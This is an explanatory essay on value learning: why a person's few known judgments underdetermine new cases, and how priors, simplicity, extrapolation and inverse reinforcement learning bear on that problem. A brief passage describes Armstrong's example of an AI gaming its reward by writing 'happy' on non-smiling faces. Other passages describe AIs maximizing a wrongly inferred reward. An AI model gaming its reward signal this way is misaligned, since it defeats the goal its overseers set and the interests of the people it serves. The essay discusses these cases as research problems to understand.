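# Which inductive biases lead models to generalize a person's values sensibly to new situations

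## Why can a person's known judgments not settle new cases by themselves?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can work out what a person cares about from what that person says, chooses and does. Whether the machine is a music service picking the next song or an assistant managing a household, it starts from a limited sample. Nobody has rated every outcome that could matter to them, so a machine that acts for a person will keep encountering outcomes outside the sample. Its predictions about those outcomes depend partly on its own assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases. Different biases can lead to quite different conclusions about what the person values, even from the same few judgments.

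A definition of "value" must cover things a person has never considered. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) defines a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is a number for how the person would rate that outcome if they encountered it. Because the rating is hypothetical, the definition includes values the person has never acted on. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it by running away from one. The set of all such pairs is the person's value function, V.

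Let S be the values that the person has expressed. S is a subset of V, and usually a tiny one. An AI system that learns from S builds its own estimate of the person's values, V′. Even if V′ agrees with V on every member of S, it could still assign any value to the outcomes outside S. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem.

The value generalization problem differs from the problem of misreading what a person does. In one of his examples, a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. Knowing that he hates anchovies would help here, although behaviour alone does not determine how to divide an action into a want and a way of acting on it. The value generalization problem would remain even if every such mistake disappeared, because it concerns outcomes about which Ben has given no sign of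 what he wants.

The things people value have no obvious common denominator. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool. If people instead valued things strictly in proportion to the pleasure and pain in them, a handful of known judgments might be enough to settle new cases. De Font-Reaulx thinks the apparent disorder is misleading, though, because people hold many of their values for the sake of other values.

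The problem is more serious for systems that can affect more outcomes. A system that only chooses the next song needs V′ to be right about songs, and other people's listening habits fill most of the gaps. A system that can affect more outcomes needs V′ to be accurate about more of them, and the added ones tend to be harder to estimate. De Font-Reaulx points out that many human situations are too personal for population data to predict well, and that a new technology or an unheard-of catastrophe has no earlier instances to generalize from. Machine learning researchers call a systematic difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it now meets distribution shift. A capable agent can cause this shift itself, since its own actions may create situations that nobody has judged before.

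### Four judgments about privacy

For example, suppose we know four of Maya's judgments about privacy. She thinks it is fine for parents to read a five-year-old's chats and for a friend to read a diary with permission. She thinks it is wrong to read a spouse's letters or for an employer to read staff's private email. These judgments don't settle what she would think if a home assistant summarized a sixteen-year-old's chats for the parents without asking.

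Her judgments fit an age rule, under which reading someone's private messages without consent is wrong unless the person is a minor. They also fit a capacity rule, under which it is wrong unless the person is too young to manage their own affairs.

| Case | Maya's judgment | Age rule | Capacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents read a five-year-old's chats | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| A friend reads a diary with permission | Fine | Fine | Fine |
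| Someone reads a spouse's letters | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| An employer reads staff's private email | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A home assistant summarizes a sixteen-year-old's chats without asking | Unknown | Fine | Wrong |

The last row assumes that a sixteen-year-old can manage their own affairs, at least when it comes to messages to friends. On that assumption, the two rules agree on everything Maya has said but disagree on the one case that matters. This is an example of underdetermination, where several incompatible hypotheses fit the same data. A hundred more verdicts on adults' letters and small children's tablets would not help choose between the rules, because they disagree only about older minors.

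Both rules reflect ideas that appear in a single sentence of 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026), which marks five years of United Nations guidance on children's rights in the digital world. The letter urges states to protect everyone under eighteen as a child while recognizing children's "evolving capacities."

The new case also differs from the old ones in a way that neither rule accounts for. In all four of Maya's judgments, a human does the reading. The assistant is a machine, and it passes on a summary instead of the messages themselves. We can't tell from her four judgments whether Maya cares about this, so the example is a small case of distribution shift.

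### Grue

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to doubt that a cleverer analysis of the four judgments would find the right rule in them. His example uses an invented colour word, "grue". For some future time t, an object is grue if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But for an emerald first dug up after t, the first generalization predicts green and the second predicts blue.

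Goodman argued that grue seems artificial, with a date in its definition, only because we start with words like green and blue. Suppose "bleen" applies to things first observed before t that are blue and to all others that are green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define green as "grue if first observed before t, and bleen otherwise", and to that person green would seem artificial because its definition includes a date.

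Grue-like rules also fit Maya's judgments. One follows the age rule for every case she judges before next January and reverses every verdict afterwards. Nobody would take this rule seriously, but it fits all four judgments as well as the age rule does, so the reasons for rejecting it must come from something other than her judgments.

### What happens to a learner without a bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness or error. People have inductive biases too. When a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by, the word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit ear" or "rabbit whisker". *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this example to show why learners need assumptions that steer them toward plausible hypotheses.

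The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, bear on whether a learner can do without an inductive bias and rely on the data alone. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with a learner who predicts each morning for three days whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier days went. Whatever method the learner follows, it makes no errors in one of the eight possible histories, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of one half, including the method of always predicting the opposite of what happened before.

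The same counting applies to Maya's judgments about privacy. Sorting cases by whether the person involved has consented and whether that person is an adult, an older minor or a young child gives six kinds of case. Maya has judged three: adults with consent, adults without it, and young children without it. Each of the other three could be fine or wrong, so eight complete sets of verdicts agree with everything she has said. The assistant's summary is fine in four of these sets and wrong in the other four, so a learner that gives all eight equal weight can only guess.

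Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, ties this result to Goodman. For every concept that a learner gets right, one can build a twin that agrees with it on all the training data and takes the opposite label everywhere else. The learner does as much worse than guessing on the twin as it does better on the original, so its average advantage over all concepts is zero. Machine learning researchers more often trace the theorems to David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Lauc thinks Goodman is the better predecessor, and for values this seems right, because Maya's judgments fit too many patterns.

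Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree with Wolpert and others who have concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. That conclusion weights every possible world equally, which is a strong assumption because it implies that the past has no bearing on the future and learning is impossible. Nobody has given a good reason to believe this. The weaker claim that still holds is that any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. In his later restatement, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert similarly emphasizes that an algorithm's performance depends on how closely its inductive biases match the actual distribution of the things it has to learn.

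Sterkenburg and Grünwald also observe that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that makes the assumptions explicit, and that mathematics can justify such a method relative to its model. In value learning, one can prove that a method does well if people's privacy rules depend on consent and age, but whether Maya's rules depend on them is a separate question about Maya.

### Bayes' rule and the prior

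Probability theory gives a precise way to write down a bias. A prior is the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. In words: multiply the prior probability of the hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, then divide by the overall probability of the data. In symbols, with h for the hypothesis and d for the data:

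P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(d | h) is the likelihood. To predict a new case, the learner weights each hypothesis's prediction by that hypothesis's posterior and adds up the results.

The prior often hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* works through the example of an urn with an unknown share of white balls. A learner that starts with every share equally probable, and then sees 90 white balls in 100 draws, puts the chance of white on the next draw at 91/102, or about 0.89. This is very close to the observed share of 0.90 because each draw supports some hypotheses over others, and a hundred draws outweigh most priors.

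Maya's four judgments, by contrast, don't favor either rule. Suppose she misstates her own view one time in twenty. The age rule and the capacity rule then each give her judgments a likelihood of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A learner that starts with a probability of 0.7 for the age rule and 0.3 for the capacity rule therefore ends with the same probabilities, and it predicts with a probability of 0.68 that Maya will call the assistant's summary fine. A learner that starts with the two probabilities reversed arrives at 0.32, even though it has the same data and also applies Bayes' rule correctly.

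In experiments on real people, the prior mattered most when judgments were few. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fitted models to individual participants' choices in moral dilemmas, using up to 20 choices each, and tested the models on held-back choices. With few choices, a model with a prior built from feedback did much better than the same model without it, but the gap narrowed as choices accumulated. So enough choices may make up for a missing prior in dilemmas like those sampled, but this does not carry over to a case like the sixteen-year-old's chats, where none of the recorded choices bear on the point in dispute.

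Many learners have no explicit list of hypotheses or priors. A neural network has only its weights, but it still generalizes in some ways more readily than in others. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which discusses how such networks learn language, compares their biases to soft Bayesian priors that make some hypotheses less likely without ruling them out. So it makes sense to ask what any learner's prior amounts to, even when nobody wrote one down.

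A learner could get its prior by studying how other people judge. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that this is a good idea in practice but cannot be the whole answer, because learning a bias is itself a learning problem. The six kinds of privacy case allow 2⁶, or 64, complete sets of verdicts. Suppose the learner knows the full set for each of a hundred neighbours and wants to predict Maya's. Of all the possible ways to continue from those hundred people to Maya, exactly one in 64 gives her any particular set. The neighbours' verdicts help only if the learner already assumes that Maya is somewhat like them.

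### Four ways to lean

Four biases have received most of the attention as candidates for this job.

A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that such a bias could work in every interesting domain. Judging by similarity extends a person's ratings of known cases to the new cases that most resemble them, so the predictions depend on which similarities count. A hierarchical Bayesian model learns from many people how values tend to vary and uses this as its prior for each individual. With in-context learning, a language model reads examples of the person's judgments in its prompt and generalizes from them without any change to its weights. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, gave nine such models examples that a moral value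 and a superficial feature explained equally well, and the models generalized by the value only 30% of the time.

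## What would make a generalization of someone's values sensible?

To compare these biases, we need a standard for a good generalization. Suppose a learner concludes that Maya would accept the assistant's summary of the sixteen-year-old's chats. We could judge this conclusion by prediction, meaning whether Maya would say the same if she faced the case. De Font-Reaulx's definition of a value implies this standard. We could also judge it by endorsement, meaning whether she would agree after learning more and thinking it over. Or we could judge the learner by its caution, meaning whether it avoids serious errors and expresses doubt where her values don't settle the matter.

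Predicting what a person will say can conflict with giving an answer she would endorse. Maya might hear about the summaries on a busy evening and say they are fine, then change her mind when she learns that they also pass on what the teenager's friends wrote in confidence. A learner that answers "fine" has correctly predicted her first response, but she would later reject that answer.

Caution can conflict with prediction too. The learner that started out favouring the age rule gave a probability of 0.68 that Maya would call the summary fine, so "fine" is its best prediction. But a sent summary can't be recalled, whereas withholding one usually does little harm. Suppose the loss is 10 for sending a summary Maya objects to and 1 for withholding one she would have accepted. The expected loss is then 0.32 × 10, or 3.2, for sending and 0.68 × 1, or 0.68, for withholding. The learner should withhold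 the summary even though it predicts that Maya would accept it. If the loss from asking Maya is only 0.5, asking is better still. Caution can't be the only standard, though, because a learner could avoid every error by asking about every case, which would save Maya no work.

### What a person would want on reflection

Philosophers call an account of values idealizing if it is based on what a person would want under better conditions, such as having full information. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

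Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restricts the proposal to an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it to complicated targets.

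The condition about the people we wish we were deals with desires a person disowns. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky uses three measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both if they got a banana and if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Maya's change of mind about the friends' messages has a short distance because one fact explains it. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, although he mentions parents and children as an exception that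 society recognizes.

CEV also includes some caution. As distance and spread increase, an extrapolated wish to do something loses force faster than an extrapolated wish to prevent something. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

One main objection is that reflection may have no single endpoint. Yudkowsky notes that different possible future Freds would probably design different AIs, and asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. Maya could spend a month reading teenagers' accounts of being watched by their parents, or talking to parents whose children had met dangerous strangers online. She would learn true things either way but might reach opposite conclusions. So whoever extrapolates her values has to choose a path of reflection, and this choice is an inductive bias.

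Yudkowsky can reply that disagreement between possible futures is just spread, and that the AI should hold back when spread is large. But to measure spread, the AI must already know which futures count as Maya growing wiser and which count as someone talking her into something. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that CEV lacks a theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise. This objection seems right for long extrapolations, but it matters little in cases like Fred's boxes, where almost any reasonable way of informing him gives the same answer.

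### Is there an answer to predict?

Prediction assumes that Maya already has an answer, so it may not be the easier standard it appears to be. One way to check this assumption is to ask people the same moral question repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition.

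The first study recruited 30 people and the second recruited 82. The researchers analysed only those who gave at least 300 responses, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, each of the six pairs of patients appeared twice per session. Three pairs were meant to be easy, and over 99% of all responses to them favoured the same patient. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. About 53% of responses favoured A.

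Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice. Stability averaged between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy pairs, but between 85.8% and 87.9% on the divisive ones. Individual scores on the divisive pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six.

People seem to reverse themselves mostly on close calls, not out of carelessness. On the patient pair above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Choices were also less stable when a model of the person's other choices rated the two patients as nearly equal.

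*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. People changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see whether their way of deciding changed. Neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but this model was less accurate than the neural networks for every group.

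This instability limits how accurate any model can appear. Suppose Maya gives one verdict on a case 87% of the time and the other verdict 13% of the time for reasons no model can foresee. A model does best by always predicting her more frequent verdict, which makes it right 87% of the time. A better inductive bias cannot remove the errors it makes the other 13% of the time. Two of her answers would agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), so a model could match her latest answer more often than her previous answer does. Researchers call agreement between repeated answers test-retest consistency, and it limits scores in the same way when they test how well relatives, or language models given extensive data about one person, predict that person's answers.

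The stability scores give a rough estimate of this ceiling, but they are slightly too high when people see each pair only a few times. Someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would still give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time on average. The ceiling also applies only to fixed predictions. If Maya is stricter about privacy when she is tired, a model given data on her sleep could exceed the ceiling.

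Some psychologists explain reversals by saying that people construct their preferences while deciding. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered as they reasoned about it. Two of them changed their minds about a patient's dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. On this view, an interviewer who asks Maya about the assistant helps produce her answer.

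If people construct their values as they make choices, it is hard to say which answer a learner should aim for. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier choices better evidence of what they value, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that a learner also needs people's reasons.

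On the easy pairs, people chose the same patient 99% of the time over two weeks, which would be strange if they made up all their moral preferences on the spot. There seems to be a definite answer to predict in many cases, and only a probability in others. De Font-Reaulx's definition gives each outcome a single number, but a distribution may be better for close calls. A learner that outputs "60% fine" could then be exactly right about Maya.

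### Is there a pattern to learn?

Even if Maya answered every question the same way each time, her answers might not follow any pattern that a learner could extend to new cases. Moral particularists think that good moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy bases this view on the holism of reasons, which holds that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, being illegal usually counts against an action, but it can count in favour if the point is to protest against the law.

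The same could be true of Maya. Being a parent seems to count in favour of reading a five-year-old's chats, but it might make it worse to read those of a sixteen-year-old who is writing to a friend about problems at home. Holism would be a problem for many standard models of preferences. For instance, the model Boerstler and colleagues fitted to people's kidney choices gives each feature a fixed weight, so an extra year of life counts equally in every pair. Dancy denies that a feature must have the same weight in every case.

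Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that the acts covered by a moral word like "wrong" must share a pattern that could be described in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012) sets out their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn the word from a finite number of examples and can then apply it to new acts. Without a shared pattern, this ability would be a mystery. The best explanation is that people have picked up on a real commonality, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it.

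Such a pattern can allow verdicts to flip. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe someone who judges an act wrong because it breaks a promise. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and decides the act was right, but returns to the first verdict after learning that it also led to many more deaths. Each reversal follows from a new fact, so a learner with enough facts could in principle predict all of them.

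One of several particularist replies that Tsu gives draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's research on concepts. People identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. People could likewise learn "wrong" from typical wrongs, even if all wrongs have no feature in common. Dancy compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker knows a range of things that "and" can do in a sentence and can understand new uses without having a single core meaning in mind.

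These replies weaken the claim that all wrong acts must share something, but a learner still needs some regularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that skill in judging new cases is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter, and if other facts strengthen or cancel them in regular ways. Some philosophers answer that moral skill can fail in utterly novel circumstances. That may be a good defense of human judges, but it is a problem for value learning, which has to handle such circumstances.

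In practice the two sides differ less than this suggests. Dancy accepts that a feature that mattered in one case might well matter in the next, which is a reason to check. He objects only to inferring that it must. A value learner can respect this by treating the patterns it finds as hypotheses to test on Maya, especially before relying on one in an unfamiliar kind of case.

Sometimes a new case changes the rule a person judges by. Cuneo and Reisner (2019), in *The Projectability Challenge to Moral Naturalism*, imagine someone who has believed for years that only harmful acts are wrong. The person then learns that a cousin has been spying on a neighbour, without using the information or harming anyone, and concludes that harmless acts can be wrong too. A learner that had captured the old rule perfectly would have predicted that the person would not judge the spying wrong.

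### When the concept itself breaks down

The meaning of spying is clear in the spying case, but new circumstances can also break the concepts people use to state their values. The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of temperature. The everyday idea of hot and cold has split into a quantity that physicists define in terms of energy and entropy, and the feeling of warmth that neuroscientists study. Concept extrapolation means carrying an old concept over into the new situation. Armstrong calls this value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a goal.

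In Maya's case, it is unclear what counts as reading someone's messages. In all four of her judgments, a person looks at the words and learns what they mean, and the content leaves the writer's control. Nobody needed to separate these events until machines could read. An email spam filter extracts a message's content without anyone learning what the message says.

| Case | A person sees the words | A person learns the content | Someone or something extracts the content |
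|---|---|---|---|
| An employer reads staff's private email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A spam filter scans a message | No | No | Yes |
| A home assistant summarizes chats for the parents | No | Yes | Yes |

Each column is a possible successor to the old concept of reading. If Maya objects to people seeing the words, the summary does not count as reading, so neither the age rule nor the capacity rule applies to it. If she objects to people learning the content, the summary counts as reading but the spam filter doesn't. Her four judgments fit all three columns equally well.

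Picking the wrong successor can defeat the purpose of a goal. Armstrong imagines an AI that gets a reward for images labelled "happy". In its training images, the word "happy" always appears on a smiling face. Once the AI can edit the text, it can write "happy" on a face that isn't smiling. Armstrong proposes that the AI detect when the word and the smile no longer appear together, and generate several candidates for what the reward could mean. A later section covers algorithms for this.

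A learner can notice such a split before anyone judges the new cases. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures of two digits, one above the other. In the labelled pictures the digits always match, so any one of hundreds of features, even the curve of a single stroke, would be enough to sort them. If the learner then sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can tell that the important question is whether the label depends on the top digit or the bottom one. Similarly, a learner that knows how spam filters and home assistants work can see which questions about reading to ask Maya.

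Armstrong thinks some extrapolations of human values are better than others, although he does not think there is a true essence of human value for them to reach. He counts the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, even though the men who wrote those words did not intend it.

### Settling new cases by precedent

The history of votes for women also fits a different view, on which people use institutions to settle new cases rather than extrapolating a fixed value to them. When a court rules on a novel dispute, people adjust their expectations and norms to the ruling, and the next argument starts from there. The values they hold afterwards are partly a product of the ruling. Women got the vote through campaigns and changes in the law, and their right to it may seem to follow directly from the original words partly because we now hold the values that this process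 helped produce.

On this view, Maya's values may not yet contain an answer about the assistant. Suppose a court decides that parents may receive a warning about danger but not a summary of a teenager's conversations. Maya might come to see the distinction as obvious and use it to judge an app that reports the teenager's location. If the court had allowed summaries, she might have come to accept them. A model trained on her earlier judgments could not have predicted her later ones without also predicting the court's decision.

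This seems a good description of how societies deal with unforeseen technologies, but it still requires an inductive bias. A judge with no precedent on home assistants has to generalize from old cases, deciding whether a summary is more like a letter or a school report. People also reject some rulings, so their earlier values still limit what an institution can settle. And a home assistant may have to act long before any court considers the question. If thousands of families get used to its summaries in the meantime, its default setting could become the precedent.

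## Does the simplest explanation of behaviour reveal a person's values?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. To apply it, a machine needs a measure of simplicity, such as description length, which is the number of bits it takes to write a hypothesis in some fixed language.

The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of an object. A list that repeats "fine" a million times has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so researchers mostly use it in proofs and rely on cruder measures in practice.

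A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving a hypothesis of L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose the age rule for Maya takes 24 bits. A grue-like version also has to include a date and an instruction to reverse the verdicts. If the date takes 16 bits (enough for any day in the next 179 years) and the instruction takes 10, the grue-like rule takes 50 bits and has about one 67-millionth of the age rule's weight. There are 65,536 such rules, one for each date, but together they still have only about a thousandth of the age rule's weight. With a simplicity prior, we can therefore dismiss the grue-like rules, which we could not do from Maya's judgments alone.

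### The choice of language

Whether a simplicity prior favours the age rule or the capacity rule depends on the language used to write them, because each rule's length depends on which concepts are basic in that language. A language with a short word for "minor" may need 10 extra bits to define being capable of managing one's own affairs, while one with a short word for "capable" may need 5 extra bits to define a minor.

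| Basic word in the language | Age rule | Capacity rule | Prior probability of the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 24 bits | 34 bits | 0.999 |
| "Capable" | 29 bits | 24 bits | 0.03 |

If Maya again misstates her view one time in twenty, a learner using the first language gives a probability of 0.95 that she will call the assistant's summary fine, while a learner using the second gives 0.08. Similarly, for Goodman's speaker of grue and bleen, "all emeralds are green" would be a longer hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue".

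By the invariance theorem, an object's complexity in any two programming languages differs by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This is because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the object.

The theorem is most helpful when hypotheses make different predictions and data are plentiful. Suppose Maya gives a judgment about an older minor that fits the capacity rule but not the age rule. This multiplies the odds for the capacity rule by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Three such judgments multiply them by 6,859, enough to overturn odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. But the theorem does not identify a correct starting language or limit the size of the constant. For two rules of about thirty bits, the constant can easily be larger than the difference in their lengths.

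### Dividing behaviour into wants and plans

So far, Maya's judgments have counted as direct reports of her values, apart from an occasional slip. A machine that learns from her actions must also work out how her wants lead to them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so with random errors, but people's errors are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that a simplicity prior cannot replace this assumption as a way to identify a person's wants and errors together.

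A planner-reward pair, (p, R), describes a person. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows.

For example, suppose an assistant watches Maya use a tablet she shares with her family. She reads her own messages. When a message for someone else appears, she looks away during the day but reads it late at night. Most of us would say she values other people's privacy and has lapses when she is tired. In the sensible pair, the reward function R rewards reading her own messages and looking away from other people's. The planner p picks the rewarded action, except late at night, when it reads whatever appears.

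Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that produce the same behaviour:

- The greedy pair has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Maya does and 0 to everything else. Its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it does exactly what Maya does.
- The anti-rational pair reverses both parts. The reward is −1 for whatever Maya does and 0 for everything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. This is again what Maya does.
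- The indifferent pair has a reward of 0 for everything. Its planner ignores the reward function and simply outputs Maya's policy.

The indifferent planner doesn't use its reward function, so it would produce the same behaviour with any other. Maya's behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible set of wants.

The sensible pair also has a reversed version, which combines the reward −R with a planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. On this account, Maya wants to invade other people's privacy but almost always fails, succeeding only when she is tired.

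A machine could use any of these pairs to predict Maya's behaviour, but the choice of pair changes the results when the machine acts for her, because it then maximizes the reward in that pair.

| Pair | What Maya supposedly wants | What a machine would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Her own messages and other people's privacy | Hide other people's messages at all hours |
| Greedy | Whatever she already does | Show her other people's messages late at night |
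| Anti-rational | The opposite of whatever she does | Hide her own messages and show her other people's by day |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Reversed sensible | To invade privacy and miss her own messages | Hide her own messages and show her other people's at all hours |

### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

One might expect these contrived pairs to be long. The proof that they are not has two steps. Let K be Kolmogorov complexity in some language. Given a program for any compatible pair, a few more bits are enough to apply the planner to the reward and get the policy:

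K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

Given a program for the policy, a few more bits are enough to build any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, these bits say "reward 1 if the action matches the policy" and "take the action with the highest reward":

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b

So a degenerate pair is at most a + b bits more complex than any compatible pair, including the simplest one. The reversed version of the sensible pair is also close in complexity to the original, because just two negations turn one into the other.

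These bounds depend on the language. A contrived language could use the single symbol "0" for the sensible pair and give every other pair a very long name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to reasonable languages, in which operations such as negation and picking the highest number take few bits. Defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem, but these operations do take few bits in ordinary programming languages.

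Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. If long running times count against a program, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy itself, and a small change to the construction makes the other two simple as well. Limiting the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. If the planner and reward must be about equally complex, one could still use the indifferent construction in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

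### How bad can the wrong pair be?

Regret is the gap between a policy's score under the true reward and the best possible score. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. It implies that if every reward function remains possible, no policy can guarantee regret below half the maximum possible.

Suppose, for example, that the best policy under some reward function would score 10 and the worst would score −10. A machine chooses a policy that scores 4, so its regret is 6. If the true reward function is the negative of this one, the same policy scores −4 when 10 was possible, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 whichever policy the machine chooses, so at least one of them must be 10 or more.

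This describes the worst case, and some wrong pairs do much less damage. A machine that adopts the greedy pair helps Maya do what she already does, including her lapses. That might be tolerable on most days, whereas a machine that adopts the reversed pair always works against her.

### Why watching longer does not help

Three judgments about older minors distinguished the age rule from the capacity rule, but no amount of behaviour can distinguish between compatible planner-reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the person's full policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This policy is equally likely under each compatible pair, so updating on it by Bayes' rule leaves the pairs' relative probabilities unchanged from the prior.

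Science has hypotheses like this too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, and it hardly matters which one a physicist uses, because both make the same predictions. With preferences the choice matters a great deal, because an AI that maximizes one reward may do the opposite of an AI that maximizes another. A commenter on the post gives the example of heroin. People who try it often behave as if they want more, so an AI could conclude that everyone wants heroin and that those who avoid it are making a mistake.

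The learner in the theorem can't tell which of Maya's actions are mistakes, even though it already knows what she would do under all conditions. A similar problem arises in physics, where we could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists every event. That description wouldn't tell us what would have happened under other conditions, but physicists can often create those conditions and see.

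### Is the sensible pair really more complex?

A simplicity prior can strongly disfavour a pair that is close to the shortest. Suppose the sensible pair takes 10,000 bits and a degenerate pair takes 10,050. The second is only half a percent longer, but the prior favours the first by 2^50 to 1, or about a quadrillion to 1. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of an earlier version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* raised the related worry that the constant in the proof could be large, and asked for an upper bound.

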